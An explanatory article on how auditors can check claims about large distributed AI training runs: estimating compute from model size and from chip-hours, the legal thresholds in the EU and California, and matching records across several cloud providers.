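# Verifying that a distributed AI training run was completed as claimed

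## What a training run is and what can be claimed about it

A training run is the long computation that turns a large AI model from a set of random numbers into a working system. For the biggest models, it uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The company that trains the model can then claim that the run finished, that it took a certain amount of computing, and that it produced a particular model. Outsiders mostly have to take such claims on trust. Verifying a run means testing these claims against records, physical evidence or repeated calculation.

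The trainer ran the training and makes the claim about it. A provider is a company, typically a cloud company, whose machines the training ran on. The auditor, who may be a regulator, a client or a hired examiner, checks the claim. If the trainer rented everything from one provider, that provider's records at least cover every machine. If it rented from three, nobody has the full set of records, because each provider has records only for its own machines, and the trainer has the training software's logs but not the providers' hardware records.

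### Steps, replicas and checkpoints

A language model is at bottom a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time. The training program takes a batch of data (a few hundred passages of text, say), computes the model's guess at each next token, or word fragment, and scores how far off the guesses were. That score is the loss. The program then works out the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how much and in which direction a small change in that weight would move the loss. Then it nudges every weight the way that lowers the loss:

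new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

One round of this is a training step, and a large run can take more than a hundred thousand of them. The learning rate sets the size of the nudge. Trainers usually schedule it in advance, with a short rise and then a long decline. The total arithmetic in all these steps is the training compute, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part.

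Real runs are a little more complicated than the formula. AdamW, a common update rule (or optimizer), keeps two running averages of past gradients for every weight and uses them to shape the next update. These averages, called the optimizer state, matter to an auditor because two runs with identical weights but different optimizer states will diverge at the next step. A checkpoint, the saved copy from which a run can resume, therefore has to hold the weights, the optimizer state, and the run's place in the data and in the schedule.

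A large model does not fit on one chip, so the trainer splits its weights across a group of chips, called a replica, that together hold one full copy. Many replicas work in parallel, each on its own share of the batch, and average their gradients at the end of each step. This averaging is a collective operation, an exchange in which every chip must take part before any can continue. Each replica then applies the same update, so the copies stay identical.

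A large training run is fragile if it halts whenever a chip fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulates a run on 150,000 chips, using the deliberately harsh assumption that each chip is interrupted once a year. At that rate, an interruption occurs about every three and a half minutes. The simulated run spent 72% of its time on useful steps if any failure halted everything, and 88% if it could continue with fewer chips while the broken ones recovered.

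Restarts also make the amount of work done ambiguous. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint at step 10,000 and crashes at step 10,400. It goes back to the checkpoint and repeats those 400 steps. If that happens twenty times in a run of 100,000 steps, the chips have computed 108,000 steps to produce a 100,000-step model. A trainer could truthfully report either number.

### When the replicas are far apart

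Inside one data centre, fast cables make it practical to average gradients at every step. Over ordinary links between data centres it is far too slow. A family of methods that began with one called DiLoCo gets round this by averaging less often. Each replica takes H steps on its own, with its own optimizer and its own data. Then the replicas compare how far each has moved from the common starting point. With M replicas,

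Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

new shared weights = θ_start − α × Δ

where θ_start stands for the shared weights at the beginning of the round, θ_m for replica m's weights H steps later, and α for a second, outer learning rate. If α is 1, this is plain averaging of the replicas' weights. Communication falls by a factor of about H.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used the method to train a 72-billion-weight model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the public internet, with H set to 30 and participants free to join and leave. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives results for a 12-billion-weight model trained with the method across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and describes training on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds at the same time as a natural application.

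An auditor of such a run cannot rely on a single step counter or a single set of weights after each step, as in a tightly coupled run. In *Covenant-72B* the replicas synchronised their weights only once every 30 steps. Each replica processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, so 1.1 trillion tokens required roughly 2.8 million steps summed across replicas, while the learning-rate schedule covered only the low hundreds of thousands of steps. A step count is therefore little use for estimating compute unless the auditor also knows how many replicas were working at each moment. Some of the work also never reached the model, because a validating program scored the replicas' updates and selected which to use, and the organisers kept slightly more replicas running than each round needed so that a spare could replace any that dropped out.

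Douillard and colleagues relax synchronization further by letting the groups of chips, which they call learners, run without waiting for each other. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives an absent learner a weight of zero. By the end, the learners have completed different numbers of local steps. The result depends on which messages arrived when, so a second run from the same start need not match. They keep a log of events so that they can replay a run exactly. They created the log for engineering convenience, but it might be the most valuable file in the run for an auditor.

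The hardware varies too. Douillard and colleagues mixed two types of Google's TPU chips in one run, and the slowest learners trailed the fastest by 18%. *Agora* (2026) describes a run in which machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting a machine again each time it came back, and the fleet shifted from older graphics cards towards newer ones with more memory. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) points out that when GPUs belong to many institutions, they sit behind firewalls and run incompatible software that no single operator controls. The auditor of a company that rents from three large clouds faces a milder version of the same problem.

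### Three claims that can come apart

The statement "We trained this model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP" contains, or at least strongly suggests, three claims, any one of which can be false while the other two are true. The completion claim is that the run finished as specified, with the planned data, number of steps and settings. The compute claim is that the run used the stated amount of computing. The origin claim is that this run produced the model the trainer delivered.

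*Covenant-72B* describes a run whose schedule changed partway through. Around step 80,000, the team saw that fewer participants had joined than the plan assumed. Reaching the target number of tokens required a longer schedule, so they held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps before letting it decline again. Late in the run, the loss stopped improving and they cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65. They report these changes openly, but if a client had paid for a run on the original schedule, it would not have been completed as specified, even with the token budget met and the right model delivered.

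A trainer can overstate its compute even if it completed the run as specified and the model is genuine. Suppose a trainer reserves 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours, and each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second. At peak, the chips would perform 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, but chips never run at peak for a whole training run. If 40% of the peak rate went into training the model (the utilisation), the true figure is 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP. A trainer that reports the peak figure has therefore overstated its compute by a factor of 2.5.

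The origin claim fails when a trainer completes the run as claimed, dislikes the result, and delivers a different model. This might be someone else's openly available model with light further training. The invoices and logs would still be accurate because the run they describe took place.

None of the three claims covers computing that the trainer did not declare. A trainer might declare 9 × 10^24 FLOP on two clouds, prove all of it, and leave out another 3 × 10^24 used on the same model with a third provider. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared computing was used as claimed from checking that no undeclared computing exists. An auditor can do the first thoroughly and learn almost nothing about the second. Spreading a run over several providers makes the omission easier, since no provider can see whether the declared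 total includes its part.

### Who asks, and which way they worry

Regulators ask about training compute because some laws base duties on it. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which put it in the "systemic risk" class, once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Which compute counts toward that total is a separate legal question. Duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can also demand technical documentation and run its own evaluations. The threshold may change, since the Commission can revise it without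 a new act of parliament. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. It covers anyone who has "trained or initiated the training of" such a model (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), so a developer cannot escape the law merely by showing that its run never finished. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier-AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California has created a voluntary class of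 accredited auditors and a register for people who audit AI, but as of mid-November 2026 had not required any developer to hire an auditor. In September the governor ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

A threshold gives the trainer a reason to underreport compute. It also makes errors matter more when the total is close to it. If a report of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP is 5% too low, the true figure is about 1.03 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. The same 5% error at 3 × 10^24 FLOP makes no difference to the regulator.

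Clients and reviewers have the opposite worry. A client that pays another company to train a model, and pays by the amount of training, loses money on every per cent of overstatement. Reviewers of research have to judge statements about scale and efficiency that they cannot possibly reproduce. When Lidin and colleagues call theirs the largest collaborative run over globally distributed machines, in both compute and model size, the interesting error for a reviewer would be one that made the run look bigger than it was. (They did publish intermediate checkpoints, which gives a sceptic something to work with.)

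States considering agreements on AI are in the regulator's position, but with less trust and no courts. Each would want to know that the others had not trained something larger than they admit. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on computing in data centres are not verifiable today but could become so with about five years of serious effort. They start from the pessimistic assumption that training across many scattered data centres will work with little loss of efficiency. The experiments above suggest that this assumption was sensible.

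### Where the question came from, and the problem of honest error

The technical question is only a few years old. In 2020 OpenAI and a group of co-authors published a report on ten ways to make claims about AI checkable. One was "high-precision compute measurement", in which a laboratory should estimate the computing behind a single project in great detail and publish what it learned. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) turned the idea into a framework in which chips save snapshots of the weights in their memory at random moments, and the trainer keeps a "training transcript" of the settings, the data and the intermediate checkpoints. An inspector then tests whether the transcript accounts for the snapshots. Running the whole training again would expose the trainer's secrets, cost as much as the original, and probably fail to reproduce it exactly. These problems led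 to later interest in spot-checks, where the auditor re-runs only randomly chosen stretches.

Shavit assumes a trainer that will break the rules if it can still look compliant. That assumption is right for a treaty, but less obviously right for a company that rented chips from three cloud providers and added up the hours incorrectly. The company's software may also have counted repeated steps twice, or a faulty chip may have returned wrong results without triggering an alarm. The resulting total is wrong in the same way as a fabricated one.

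Whether a false claim was an honest mistake can matter legally. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about compliance, but an analysis by the California State Assembly lists an amendment exempting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor therefore has to collect evidence that could support either finding, usually before knowing which it will be. A total that is 8% too high doesn't by itself show whether the trainer acted in good faith. The trainer has a good explanation if the raw logs survive and show twenty restarts with the repeated steps counted in the total. That explanation is harder to believe if the logs are gone or every mistake favours the trainer.

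## Calculating how much compute a run should have used

An auditor can estimate a run's training compute from the amount of arithmetic needed to train a model of the claimed size on the claimed amount of data, or from the amount the chips could have done in the time. The trainer supplies the model's size and the amount of data, while the number of chips and hours can come from the providers' billing records, so a trainer who exaggerates one set of figures has to get the other to match.

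*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods and says standard ways of applying them are needed, because complicated model designs make the counting ambiguous. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to apply the AI Act's threshold, accept either method.

### Counting from the model

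The usual formula is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights, or parameters, that each token passes through and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting multiplications and additions. Most of a language model consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers, x, by a table of weights, W. In the forward pass, which produces the model's guess, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which produces the gradient, needs two products of the same size for each layer. One multiplies the error signal by W, to carry it back to the previous layer. The other multiplies the error signal by x, to find how each weight should change. Those two products cost 4 FLOP per weight, which makes 6 in all.

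D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model is trained 164 times on a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion. An auditor who used the size of the dataset instead would get a compute estimate 164 times too small.

The formula's largest omission is usually attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones in the same passage. In a standard design, attention adds a fraction of about s/(12d) to the total, where s is the length of the passage in tokens and d is the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% for passages of 8,192 tokens and 67% for passages of 131,072 tokens. Throughput figures in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) imply about 1.1 times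 6N operations per token in the main stages of training and 3.3 times 6N in a stage that used passages of 262,144 tokens.

The other omissions are mostly small. The optimizer updates each weight once per step, which adds little compute when a step covers millions of tokens. The formula also slightly overcounts, because N includes a table of word fragments whose entries the model looks up rather than multiplies. In Llama 3.1 405B, that table is about half a per cent of the weights.

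### Counting from the hardware

The second estimate is

C = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

A chip-hour is one AI chip reserved for one hour, whether or not it did useful work. The auditor calculates chip-hours by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they were reserved. If a run used several providers or types of chip, the auditor does this separately for each and adds the results.

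The weak point in a hardware-based estimate is utilisation, which trainers usually calculate by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the FLOP per token, then dividing by the chips' combined peak rate. This calculation uses the trainer's own figures for model size and speed, so a hardware estimate that takes the trainer's utilisation on trust is much less independent of the trainer's claims than it looks.

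It is better to divide 6ND by the FLOP the chips could have done at their peak rate, and check whether the resulting utilisation is believable. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) takes 794.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second as the fastest matrix multiplication achievable on an H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip with a nominal peak of 989 × 10^12. This gives a practical ceiling of 80% of peak, before allowing for communication and the other work in a training run. The training runs in the same paper averaged 56%.

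### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is an old model by now, but Meta disclosed enough to carry out the whole calculation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

The paper's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. Meta's model card puts the training time at 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. At peak, the chips would have done

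30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 = 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP

The implied utilisation is 34.5%. (The card also has a total of 39.3 million chip-hours, which covers three models. An auditor who used that number by mistake would get 27%.)

Meta's engineers reported a utilisation of 38% to 43%. They measured 400 × 10^12 FLOP per second per chip on 16,384 chips with 8,192-token passages. At that rate, 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP should take 26.3 million chip-hours, which is 4.5 million fewer than the model card lists.

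Some of the gap is time lost to interruptions. The engineers measured utilisation only while the run was working, but chip-hours also accumulate while it restarts. The paper reports effective training time above 90%, so interruptions can explain at most 2.9 million of the extra chip-hours.

The other 1.6 million may come from a difference in counting. NVIDIA's benchmark for this model counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a passage of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65 × 10^12 per token. This is 9% more than 6N, apparently because NVIDIA counts attention between every pair of tokens, although each token needs only the earlier ones. If Meta's engineers counted the same way when they measured 400 × 10^12 FLOP per second, the run needed 28.7 million chip-hours at that rate. With 7% of lost time added, the total is 30.8 million, almost exactly the figure on the card.

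This match is closer than the evidence justifies. The run also processed about 800 billion tokens in longer passages, where attention takes more compute per token. The model card reports chip-hours for "training each model", which may include fine-tuning after the main run, but its token counts cover only the main run. Still, every item in the reconciliation is ordinary, and an honest, well-documented run came out about 15% below its reported speed.

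### More recent runs

Several more recent developers have disclosed parameters, tokens and chip-hours together. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open 70-billion-parameter model from Switzerland. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* gives a combined total for two models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) covers a much smaller run. For every run, the table calculates compute as 6ND and assumes a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second for each chip.

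| Run | 6ND (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.79 × 10^25 | 30.84 million | 34.5% |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | about 6 million | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.38 million | 24% |
| 3-billion-parameter persona model | 9.0 × 10^21 | 6,300 | 40% |

The small run is the easiest to check. It took 254,313 steps of about 0.56 seconds each on 160 chips, which is about 40 hours, or 6,330 chip-hours. A run this short has little time for problems to occur, and its reported utilisation of about 42% is close to the implied 40%.

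Utilisation is harder to calculate for Apertus because it depends on which chip-hours are counted. The Apertus team's own compute figure is 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, 7% above 6ND, which raises the implied utilisation to 32%. But their 6 million chip-hours leave out failures, downtime and some early performance problems. They also estimate that, on a system already set up, training would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips with overheads included. That is 8.8 million chip-hours, which gives a utilisation of 21%. Before calculating anything, an auditor needs to know whether "chip-hours" means hours reserved or hours spent on successful steps.

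### What moves the answer

The figure for Llama 4 is probably low because Scout and Maverick are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of weights (the experts) and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N is the number of active parameters (17 billion for each), not the total (109 billion for Scout and 400 billion for Maverick). The hardware check reveals the mistake of using total parameters, because the formula would then give 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP for training, three times what the chips could have done at peak.

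Whether the calculation uses active or total parameters can also determine whether a run exceeds a legal compute threshold. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 23.4 billion active parameters out of 501.3 billion, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The active parameters give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for this first stage of training, a third of the European threshold, while the total parameters would give 7.2 × 10^25, or seven times the threshold.

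Mixture-of-experts models also use chips less efficiently, because the chips spend more time moving data. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared models of matched size, data and training length. Mean utilisation fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32, and the median run with 32 experts took 1.69 times as many chip-hours. Utilisation in the low twenties is therefore no cause for suspicion in a mixture-of-experts model, though it would be odd in an ordinary one.

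A chip's peak rate depends on the number format. An H100's peak is 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 × 10^12 in the 8-bit format FP8, so "40% utilisation" can mean two rates that differ by a factor of two. The format doesn't change 6ND, because the model still needs the same number of operations. When a run mixes formats, the auditor needs to know which peak the trainer used to calculate utilisation.

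Recomputed activations can cause a less obvious error. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the backward pass needs them. To save memory, a trainer can discard them and recompute them later. Doing this for the whole model adds a second forward pass, so the chips perform 8 FLOP per weight per token instead of 6. A trainer who counts all the arithmetic on the chips might then report 40% utilisation when the figure without recomputation is 30%. Meta's engineers avoided recomputation on passages of 8,192 tokens, so it probably doesn't affect the main stage of the Llama reconciliation.

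The chips also compute some steps that the final model does not reflect. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that around 4.5% of computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging. If the final model reflects the other 95.5%, the chips did 1/0.955, or 1.047, times the work that the final token count implies. Google also reports that the chips spent 93.4% of the run's time computing. With both effects, a system that trains at 40% utilisation when nothing goes wrong would average 0.40 × 0.934 × 0.955, or 35.7%, over the whole run. This drop is about the size of the gap for Llama.

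### What the European Commission counts

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the total should include. For the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission counts cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, fine-tuning, and generating synthetic data (training text written by a model) that isn't publicly accessible. Discarded synthetic data counts too, so if a trainer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the total includes the compute for all 100. If a trainer builds a model by merging others, the compute used to make each of them also counts.

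The Commission lets trainers leave out:

- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work;
- exploratory research, and failed experiments in making synthetic data;
- the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers;
- recomputed activations.

All operations count equally, whatever the number format. Replays and rollbacks are on neither list. Steps that the trainer later undid arguably contributed nothing to the model, but replays and rollbacks add around 5%, so whether to count them rarely matters.

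These rules can change the answer a great deal. *It's All Training* (2026) records 16,044 chip-hours of work on a synthetic dataset, of which 6,145 produced the final version and the rest was exploratory. The Commission would count at most the 6,145, and none if the dataset is publicly accessible. The project also paid for 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These ran on Google's machines, so the project's chip-hours don't include them, and an outsider can't apply the formula to them without knowing Gemini's active parameter count.

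*Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists three compute totals for Google's Gemma 3 12B, which was trained by distillation: 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP for the model alone, 2.46 × 10^24 with the teacher's forward passes, and 5.80 × 10^24 with the teacher's training as well. The most natural reading of the Commission's guidelines gives 2.46 × 10^24, because the exemption covers training the teacher but does not mention running it.

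Reinforcement learning is where the simple formula struggles most. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Writing an attempt takes only forward passes, at 2N FLOP per token. Learning from it costs the usual 6N. With G tokens generated and T tokens trained on,

C = 2 × N × G + 6 × N × T

Beam's trainers used about 10,500 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model made over 100 million attempts. If every attempt was 20,000 tokens long and went into training, the formula gives 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. At 200,000 tokens each, it gives ten times as much, which is more than the whole first stage of training. The hardware estimate is just as uncertain, because it depends on utilisation. At a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second each, the chips could have done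 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so 6% utilisation would be enough to match the first stage. Utilisation can easily be that low in this kind of work, and *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that its own stayed well below 10% in the stages after the main run. For such a stage, an auditor should ask for logged token counts and not rely on either formula alone. Published totals often omit the compute for these stages, as *Limite 1B* (2026) openly does in its own compute comparison.

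Trainers may use any method that in their best judgement is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and the Commission expects them to document their assumptions. This margin is generous enough that a trainer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP and be within it when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

The Commission's examples can also mislead a careless reader. They assume 50% utilisation when only a model's chip-hours are known. This would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, 45% more than 6ND, and about twice 6ND for the Llama 4 pair. The guidelines also recommend 6ND only for "large" models, which a footnote defines as those with many more parameters than a twelfth of the passage length. Every modern language model meets that definition. A more useful test compares a twelfth of the passage length with the model's width, as in the attention formula above,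 and training on very long passages fails that test.

*EngGPT2* documents its compute count well. It multiplies chip-hours by the measured rate for each phase and gets about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. It lists one phase at about 2,000 chip-hours, but also reports that the phase took 20 hours on up to 512 chips, which could be as much as 10,240 chip-hours. An auditor should ask about this discrepancy but need not pursue it further, because even the higher figure would raise the total by only about 2%.

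### Why equal compute need not mean an equal model

Even for ordinary training, a client who has confirmed the FLOP still can't be sure of the model's quality, because the same compute can train a small model on a lot of data or a large model on less. Meta's researchers trained a range of model sizes at each of several fixed budgets and found that each budget had its own best size, although choosing a different size reduced quality less as budgets grew.

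Synchronising replicas less often can also change the model a run produces, even when the FLOP stay the same. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 1 and should reach 0, and two replicas train it with a learning rate of 0.5. Replica A's gradient equals the weight, and replica B's gradient is always 0. If the replicas average their gradients at every step, each step multiplies the weight by 0.75, and after two steps it is 0.5625. If each replica instead takes two steps alone before they average their weights, A goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, B stays at 1, and the average is 0.625. Both versions compute four gradients, so they use the same FLOP. The rarely synchronised version ends further from 0 here, but an outer learning rate of 1.2 instead of 1 would have brought it to 0.55, closer than either.

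The effect can go either way. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fits separate scaling laws for DiLoCo, the method of infrequent averaging described earlier. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, and DiLoCo needs its own because settings such as the outer learning rate have no counterpart in ordinary training. The laws predicted that in many cases DiLoCo would reach a lower loss than ordinary training on the same number of tokens. Larger test runs confirmed this, with communication cut by a factor of more than 100.

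An auditor can't reliably infer a DiLoCo run's compute from the finished model's loss using a scaling law for ordinary training, because a surprisingly good or bad loss may reflect only how often the replicas synchronised and how well the trainer tuned the outer learning rate. The auditor should also check that the run was a DiLoCo run, since not all distributed runs are. Google, for example, trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centres with the replicas in step throughout.

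### How large a mismatch should prompt questions

An auditor can draw up a rough error budget from the published runs. Differences in counting attention can add up to 9% at ordinary passage lengths, lost time up to about 10%, and discarded steps about 5%, which compound to roughly 25%. A hardware estimate based on the trainer's best measured speed can therefore exceed 6ND by up to a quarter without anything unusual having happened. Once the auditor has used records to correct for each of these, the two figures should agree much more closely. A reasonable rule is to ask for an explanation when the remaining difference is more than 10%, and to treat differences below about 5% as noise. For example, Meta saw throughput vary by 1% to 2% with the time of day because of the midday heat.

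The direction of the gap matters as much as its size, because nearly all legitimate overheads push the implied utilisation below the measured speed. If the implied utilisation is higher, the trainer is claiming more training than the declared chips seem able to have done, and even a gap of a few per cent is worth asking about. The trainer may have overstated the number of tokens or used chips it didn't declare.

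Even so, the check is fairly weak against modest exaggeration. If Meta had claimed 10% more tokens for Llama 3.1 405B on the same chip-hours, the implied utilisation would have been 38%, still within the reported range. Meta would have had to claim about 19.5 trillion tokens, 25% more than it did, before the implied utilisation passed 43%, the highest it reported.

If the implied utilisation is too low, the worry is that the unexplained chip-hours were used to train something else. The auditor should convert percentages into FLOP to see how much training that could have been. In the Llama run, lost time could not explain 1.6 million chip-hours, only about 5% of the total. At 400 × 10^12 FLOP per second per chip, those hours could supply 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about two-thirds of the first stage of Beam's training. An inspector looking for undeclared training would need to account for them, although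 a client could reasonably ignore them.

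## Collecting and matching records from several cloud providers

A hardware-based compute estimate is only as accurate as the chip-hour count it uses. For rented machines, the best source for that count is usually the cloud provider, which counts chip-hours to bill for them. If a run used several providers, the auditor has to collect records from each and combine them into one record.

### What a provider holds

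*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest treatment of using these records to check AI developers. It compares cloud providers to banks, which keep records and verify customers for regulators. Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six providers in late 2023 and early 2024, and read the privacy policies of large and small providers, to find out what information they collect without reading a customer's code or data.

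| Record | Who keeps it | Could the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, payment details, login locations | Providers, routinely | Yes, much of it |
| Hardware reserved, and for how long | Providers, routinely, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Energy use and network traffic | Providers, routinely, for maintenance | Yes, but the run would probably slow down |
| Chip and memory utilisation | Some providers | Yes, but the run would probably slow down |
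| Code, data and training settings | Only the trainer | Yes |

The reservation record is the most useful, partly because it determines the bill, so the provider loses money if it undercounts and the customer complains if it notices an overcount. This protection is weaker when the provider and the trainer are the same company, as at Google, or have close financial ties, as Microsoft has with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that companies in these relationships have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

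Reservation records show only the most a customer could have computed. If a provider reads the counters on its chips, the auditor can estimate more closely what the customer did compute. Energy records can confirm that machines were busy, since a working server draws far more power than an idle one. But power does not rise in proportion to arithmetic, so the auditor would have to calibrate the relationship for each type of chip. The auditor can also use software to guess what kind of work a cluster is doing. One set of classifiers reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model, although researchers had produced most of the test workloads, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre.

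Even perfect provider records omit most details of a training run. Only the trainer knows the loss, the step count, which machines belonged to which replica, and which steps it later discarded. A provider can confirm that 1,000 chips were busy for 1,000 hours, but not that they were training the claimed model.

### What governments have adopted

Heim and colleagues wanted providers to verify large customers and estimate their compute. Governments have taken up customer verification much more than compute estimation. The US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but it was still a proposal in March 2025.

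Requirements for data centres to check their customers have instead come through export controls on chips. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that officials attach them to export licences case by case. A broader US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the government expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers remote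 access used to train models for such companies.

The rule comes close to the auditor's problem in one respect, because it adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The limit applies to the rate of computing, not the total, so 760 H100s running at 40% utilisation could still reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year.

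A bill that would let the US government directly control remote access passed the House of Representatives in January but had not cleared the Senate by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. The EU already requires data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy consumption and their incoming and outgoing traffic, but only as site totals that combine all customers. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

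None of these measures requires a provider to report how much computing a particular run used. For now, the auditor needs the trainer's written permission for each provider to release its records. The providers should send the records directly to the auditor, not through the trainer.

### Putting the records on one scale

The auditor first needs to know which accounts were used for the run. A trainer may have rented compute through a subsidiary, a reseller or one researcher's account, so a search by account name will miss some. Asking each provider to search by legal entity, ultimate parent company and payment details works better.

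When a provider resells another provider's chips, an auditor may count them twice. Suppose a provider rents 500 chips from another provider and then rents them to the trainer. Both companies have accurate records of the same 500 chips, and an auditor who adds the two totals gets 1,000. If both records listed the chips' serial numbers, the auditor could spot the overlap.

Billing units also differ. Providers bill on-demand machines in units from a second to an hour, and reserved machines over days or months. Say one provider supplied 128 eight-chip servers for exactly 500 hours, or 512,000 chip-hours. Another reserved 64 such servers for 30 days, or 368,640 chip-hours, but the run used them for only 26 days. The auditor should enter 319,488 chip-hours of use for the second provider and list the other 49,152 separately, because the trainer paid for them and may have used them for something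 else. (If the servers were broken, there may also be a dispute over whose fault that was.)

Cloud providers may record times in different time zones. For example, one provider's record might end at 18:00 in Oregon in summer, while the next provider's begins at 02:00 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If the auditor ignores the time zones, the run seems to have stopped for eight hours. In UTC, the first record ends at 01:00, so the gap is one hour.

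### Runs that pass from one provider to the next

When a run moves between providers, the total is the sum of the stretches run on each one, and mistakes tend to happen at the handovers. At each handover, the auditor wants to confirm that the next provider's machines started from the checkpoint the previous provider's machines produced.

A commitment can show that the checkpoint loaded at the next provider is the same one saved at the first. The trainer runs the checkpoint through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same code. When the first provider's part of the run ends, the trainer sends the auditor this code, the time and the step number. Before the next part begins, the trainer computes the code again from the file the new machines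 have loaded, and the two codes should match.

The traffic records offer a second test of the handover. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a checkpoint that stores each weight and AdamW's two running averages at 4 bytes apiece takes up

70 × 10^9 × 12 bytes = 840 GB

so roughly that much data should have left one provider and arrived at the other between the two stretches.

A mismatch between the codes can be innocent. Trainers often rearrange a checkpoint when they move to a cluster of a different size, which changes the file and therefore its code, even though every weight stays the same. The trainer should commit to the file before and after the conversion and keep the conversion program, so that the auditor can repeat the conversion. The timing of the codes matters more, because a trainer that lodges them all after the run is over could have computed them from any convenient set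 of files.

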